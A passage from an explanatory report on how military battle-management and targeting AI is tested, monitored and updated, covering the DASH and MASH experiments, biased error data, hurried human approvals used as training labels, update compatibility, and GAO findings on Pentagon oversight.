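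DASH 2, held in the summer, tested how quickly software could recommend actions. *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that the software took less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams of people working alone. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that two vendors' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 for each problem. Reviewing one problem's options at one minute each would take a person five hours, so in practice the operator depends on the software's ranking and may look at only the top few.

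DASH 3, held in September, compared whole plans, which the military calls courses of action. *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an official DVIDS account, describes seven software teams, six from industry and one from the Air Force, working with American, Canadian and British operators. The tasks ranged from standard ones, such as planning an airstrike, to less familiar ones, such as protecting a disabled navy ship that was adrift.

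People typically took about 19 minutes to produce a plan, and evaluators judged 48% of their plans viable and tactically valid. The software was up to 90% faster, and the best tool scored 97%. The Air Force team also observed no hallucinations (invented facts) in the software's output.

Several features of the experiment favoured the software. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives an account from Colonel John Ohlund, who ran it. The organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, including tables of weapons data, and the human planners forgot parts of it. They also worked with unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they knew. The developers of the winning tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet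 and translated the written guidance into a form their software could use.

The comparison also sets the best tool against human performance in general. If seven tools each had a long-run rate of 85% valid plans, and each produced 30 plans, the luckiest would still score around 94%. Breaking Defense does not report how many plans either percentage is based on. A score of 97% could mean 33 valid plans out of 34, and the tool's true rate could then plausibly be as low as 85%.

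Assessing human-machine teaming requires knowing how often an operator working with the tool notices an invalid plan, and that figure is missing. If 3% of plans are invalid and the software offers 300 options, nine of them are invalid. People who struggled to make a valid plan in the time allowed may also struggle to recognise an invalid one. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said the software gave the crews a solid starting point, which is promising but does not show whether they corrected its errors.

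Ohlund qualifies the headline figures by noting that none of the tools was ready for operational planning staffs and that making courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. DASH 3 is evidence that software can quickly draft good plans from well-prepared data, but it does not show how well a crew would do with such software when an enemy corrupts the data.

The Air Force followed the earlier events with a larger experiment, MASH, in 2026. *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes the aim as combining tools from those events and using them on problems that cross air, space, sea, land and cyberspace. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions and better teaming. Neither improvement would be much evidence about safety without a count of the errors that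 crews caught and missed.

Another DASH experiment put a Space Force member in charge of a mixed crew and collected data on workload. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that operators and developers worked on the same floor, so developers could change the software almost as soon as an operator complained. This is probably the shortest update loop in the American military. It also makes the experiment a weaker test, because operators who help shape a tool get to know it unusually well. A crew that receives the finished version a year later will lack that experience, so testers should repeat the trial with people who had no part in the design.

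### Errors that nobody looked for

Good tests need good data from operations, but those data are usually biased towards errors that somebody had a reason to look for. Suppose an armed force carries out 100 strikes, investigates the 20 that led to complaints, and finds mistakes in eight of them. Neither 8% nor 40% is a reliable error rate for all 100 strikes, because the first figure assumes that the other 80 strikes were all correct and the second assumes that strikes with complaints are typical.

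The number of complaints also depends on how easily people can report a strike. A strike near a town with journalists and telephones will produce more complaints than one on a remote farm, so the weapon may appear more dangerous in towns even if it makes more mistakes on farms. Engineers who trust the record will then prioritize errors in towns over the more frequent ones on farms.

Armed forces can estimate how often mistakes happen by picking some cases at random and investigating them as thoroughly as the suspicious ones. Suppose 20 of 100 strikes draw complaints, and investigators find mistakes in eight of them. If they also examine a random 20 of the other 80 and find one mistake, they can estimate that there are about four among the 80, and so about 12 among all 100. The estimate is rough, because one mistake in 20 is compatible with a wide range of rates, but it covers all the strikes,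 including those without complaints. Armed forces would rather investigate only where something seems to have gone wrong, because investigations take time and sometimes put people in danger.

### Approvals that teach the software its own mistakes

When a person approves a target that software recommended, the approval shows only what that person clicked and doesn't confirm what was on the ground. These responses are still tempting to use as training data because the software can collect thousands of them a day.

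Suppose the software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 900 are correct and 100 are wrong, and, for simplicity, that reviewers approve all the correct ones. The table shows how well the software would appear to perform if engineers counted each approval as a correct recommendation and each refusal as an error.

| Review | Wrong recommendations refused | Total approved | Apparent accuracy | Wrong targets stored as correct |
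|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 | 910 | 91% | 10 |
| Hurried | 40 | 960 | 96% | 60 |
| Automatic approval | 0 | 1,000 | 100% | 100 |

The software's real accuracy is 90% in every row, but its apparent accuracy rises as people check it less carefully. A commander who watches only the apparent accuracy might trust the software more and give reviewers even less time.

Retraining makes the problem worse if engineers treat the hurried approvals as correct answers, because 60 mistakes then become training examples. These mistakes are systematic, since they are the ones that people in a hurry find most convincing. The next version may repeat them with higher confidence, reviewers will find them even harder to refuse, and the measured agreement between people and software will rise.

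Engineers can prevent this by labelling "approved" and "confirmed" targets separately, and treating a target as confirmed only when evidence from another source supports it. They should also record how long the reviewer took and which images the reviewer opened, because an approval given after four seconds with no image open reflects how the review was done and is hardly any evidence about the target. The drawback is that the training data becomes much smaller and over-represents places where confirmation is easy.

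### Better software, worse team

An update based on sound data can make the software more accurate and still make the team perform worse. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will need to return to hospital. The software is right 95% of the time, and the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98% but introduces errors on elderly patients, whose predictions the doctor no longer checks.

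Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update preserves what users have learned:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

The score is 1 if the update makes no new errors, and 0 if it fails on everything the old version got right. Two updates can have the same accuracy and very different scores, as in this example with 100 vehicles.

| | Old version | Update A | Update B |
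|---|---|---|---|
| Right in total | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| Still right among the old version's 80 successes | – | 80 | 65 |
| Now right among the old version's 20 errors | – | 5 | 20 |
| Compatibility | – | 1.00 | 0.81 |

In one experiment, people recruited online played a game with an AI assistant called Marvin, which labelled objects as defective or not. Players could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves for no gain or loss. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who always accepted would earn nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn which kinds of object Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

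After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Players did better if the update introduced no new kinds of error. If it introduced new kinds, they earned less than they would have with the old version, because they had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again.

An update that improves the assistant can still cost a player most of their earnings. A player who knows exactly when the old version is wrong accepts its 80 correct answers out of 100 and earns $3.20. With update A, the same habits still earn $3.20, and the player can earn a little more by learning what has improved. With update B, 15 of the 80 answers the player accepts are now wrong, so the earnings fall to 65 × 4 cents − 15 × 16 cents, or 20 cents.

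Ordinary training does not prevent such updates. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then again on 5,000, using data on crime, credit and deaths in hospital. Accuracy improved every time, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. They suggest adding a penalty for new errors during retraining:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases that the old version got right

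Here "loss" is the quantity that training tries to reduce, and λ sets how much weight engineers give to new errors. In tests, a moderate λ made updates noticeably more compatible while reducing accuracy only slightly, but very high compatibility reduced accuracy more. Engineers should not simply maximise the compatibility score, because an update that fixes a deadly fault may be worth introducing even if it confuses people for a while.

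The experiment has clear limits for military use. The objects were abstract, and the designers made sure that players could never learn to judge them by eye, whereas an operator can recognise a crane in a picture. The compatibility score also counts every error equally. For example, the retrained detector cuts false flags from 5% to 2% but catches 85% of launchers instead of 95%. Among the square's 1,000 vehicles, its accuracy rises from 95% to almost 98%. If its only new error is the one extra launcher it misses on average, its compatibility score is 99.9% for all vehicles but 89% for launchers alone. A force should therefore calculate the score separately for each kind of vehicle that matters.

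Later work tried to fit updates to individual users, who have learned different things. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the penalty to do this and finds that the benefit varies widely. In one set of results, the best method for each of six groups of users improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by about 4% to 60%. Personal versions have an obvious drawback for weapons, since each operator's detector would need its own set of test results. Research on the wider problem remains limited, and the NIST report of 2026 still lists the lack of work on feedback between people and AI as an obstacle to monitoring.

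### Who monitors the system after deployment

All these corrections need someone whose job is to collect the evidence. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report to Congress published on 14 October 2026, examined whether the Pentagon has such people. It covers one AI project in each of ten parts of the department. The projects include automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which is software that carries out tasks with little supervision.

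EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven of the ten officials said someone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, while three did not know. Six said their offices had identified risks in operational use, and four said they had not.

People who answered "don't know" may work on systems that another office monitors. The answer is still worrying from people involved in building those systems, because engineers have to design the logs before anyone can monitor them. Engineers can hardly know what to record if they don't know who will read the logs.

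GAO did not choose the ten projects to represent the 378 AI uses that the department had reported by February 2026. Officials answered its questions between June and August 2025, before the current push for faster adoption. KJZZ quotes the review's director, Alissa Czyz, as saying that the Pentagon's principles, which encourage real-time monitoring, come from a memo, not a binding instruction. An official who ignored them would not necessarily have broken a rule.

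Other findings show obstacles to feedback. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that a Marine Corps respondent could not use the department's responsible-AI tools on classified systems, and that an Air Force respondent found suppliers' proprietary models opaque. The council where different parts of the department share such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of these parts told GAO that collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that period. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished.

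Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage in the division that runs the programme. The Pentagon had done neither by 22 October. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the outlet that the shortage could make it harder to teach the force about AI, including when not to delegate a decision to a machine.

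In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth argued that moving too slowly with military AI is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". That may or may not justify shorter reviews, but it is a weak reason to neglect monitoring, because most monitoring happens after a system is in use and does not delay it. A force that tests less before deployment also has more need to monitor its systems afterwards.

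### A shared record and a smaller test office

The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's draft defence bill would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Pooling reports would make rare errors easier to detect. Suppose an aircraft locks on to the wrong vehicle once in 400 flights, and twelve units each make 100 flights. Any one unit would have only a 22% chance of seeing the error, and a unit that did see it might dismiss it as a freak event. Together, the twelve units could expect three cases and would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

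Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than accidents and kill nobody. But people report them only if they trust that a report will not end their career. A repository for these reports would also need to record the number of flights, since three errors in 1,200 flights and three in 30 call for different responses. It would have to separate the lessons from classified details, or most crews would not be allowed to read them.

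The Pentagon's budget request would cut the operational test office by two-thirds. If the number of trials fell in proportion, a programme of 300 would shrink to 100. With no failures in 100 trials, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, compared with 1% after 300. Trials may not fall that far, because the armed services and suppliers also run tests and simulators are getting cheaper. But suppliers want to sell their systems and the services want to field them, so it matters that some testers are independent of both.

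An incident repository cannot replace those tests, because it collects failures only after units have begun to use the system, when a failure may harm civilians or friendly troops. It is most useful for identifying situations that testers forgot.

### Which changes need new training or a new review

Operators need new training when a change makes their predictions about the system wrong, and lawyers need to review the system again when a change alters a fact on which their approval depended. The following examples for the search aircraft show that a change can require one without the other.

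| Change | Operators | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Faster software with identical outputs in repeat tests | A short notice | No new review |
| Fewer errors, all of familiar kinds | A briefing with examples | A check that the results stay within the approved limits |
| Fewer errors, but some of a new kind, such as fire engines | Practice with the new errors before the next flight | A new look at distinction, because the new errors may fall on civilians |
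| A new type of target | Full training | A new review |
| A move from desert to farmland, with the same software | A briefing on local traffic, and practice if the mix is very different | A new look at the expected share of correct alerts and at civilian arrivals |
| Permission to finish an approved attack after the link fails | Training with jamming | A new review, because the human role has changed |
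| Two aircraft for each operator instead of one | New team tests and training | A new look, because the approval assumed 60 seconds for each alert |
| Enemy launchers disguised as crane lorries | An immediate warning | A new look if the old test results no longer apply |

Several of these changes leave the software untouched, so a rule triggered only by new versions would not cover them. Directive 3000.09 partly addresses this, since a substantial change in environment or expected countermeasures can send an approved autonomous weapon back to senior officials. A change in the number of aircraft per operator is easier to overlook because it may look like a staffing decision.

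Engineers can use a small test to find out whether operators need practice with a new detector. They run the old and new detectors on the same recordings, pick 30 cases in which the answers differ, and ask operators what they expect the aircraft to do. If operators predict the new answers well after a short briefing, the briefing may be enough. If they keep predicting the old ones, they need time in a simulator.

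The new detector can also run on real flights with its output hidden from operators, while the old one still produces the alerts. Engineers can then compare the two under operational conditions before any operator acts on the new detector's output. This takes time, and a unit whose current detector misses a new enemy launcher may not be able to wait. In that case, the commander could install the update at once but require a second person to check each approval until the comparison is complete.

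Small changes can add up. Suppose a force allows an update without a new review if the catch rate falls by no more than one percentage point. Ten such updates could lower the rate from 95% to 85% without triggering a review. Engineers should therefore compare every update with both the version the lawyers last reviewed and the version the operators last trained on, which may differ.
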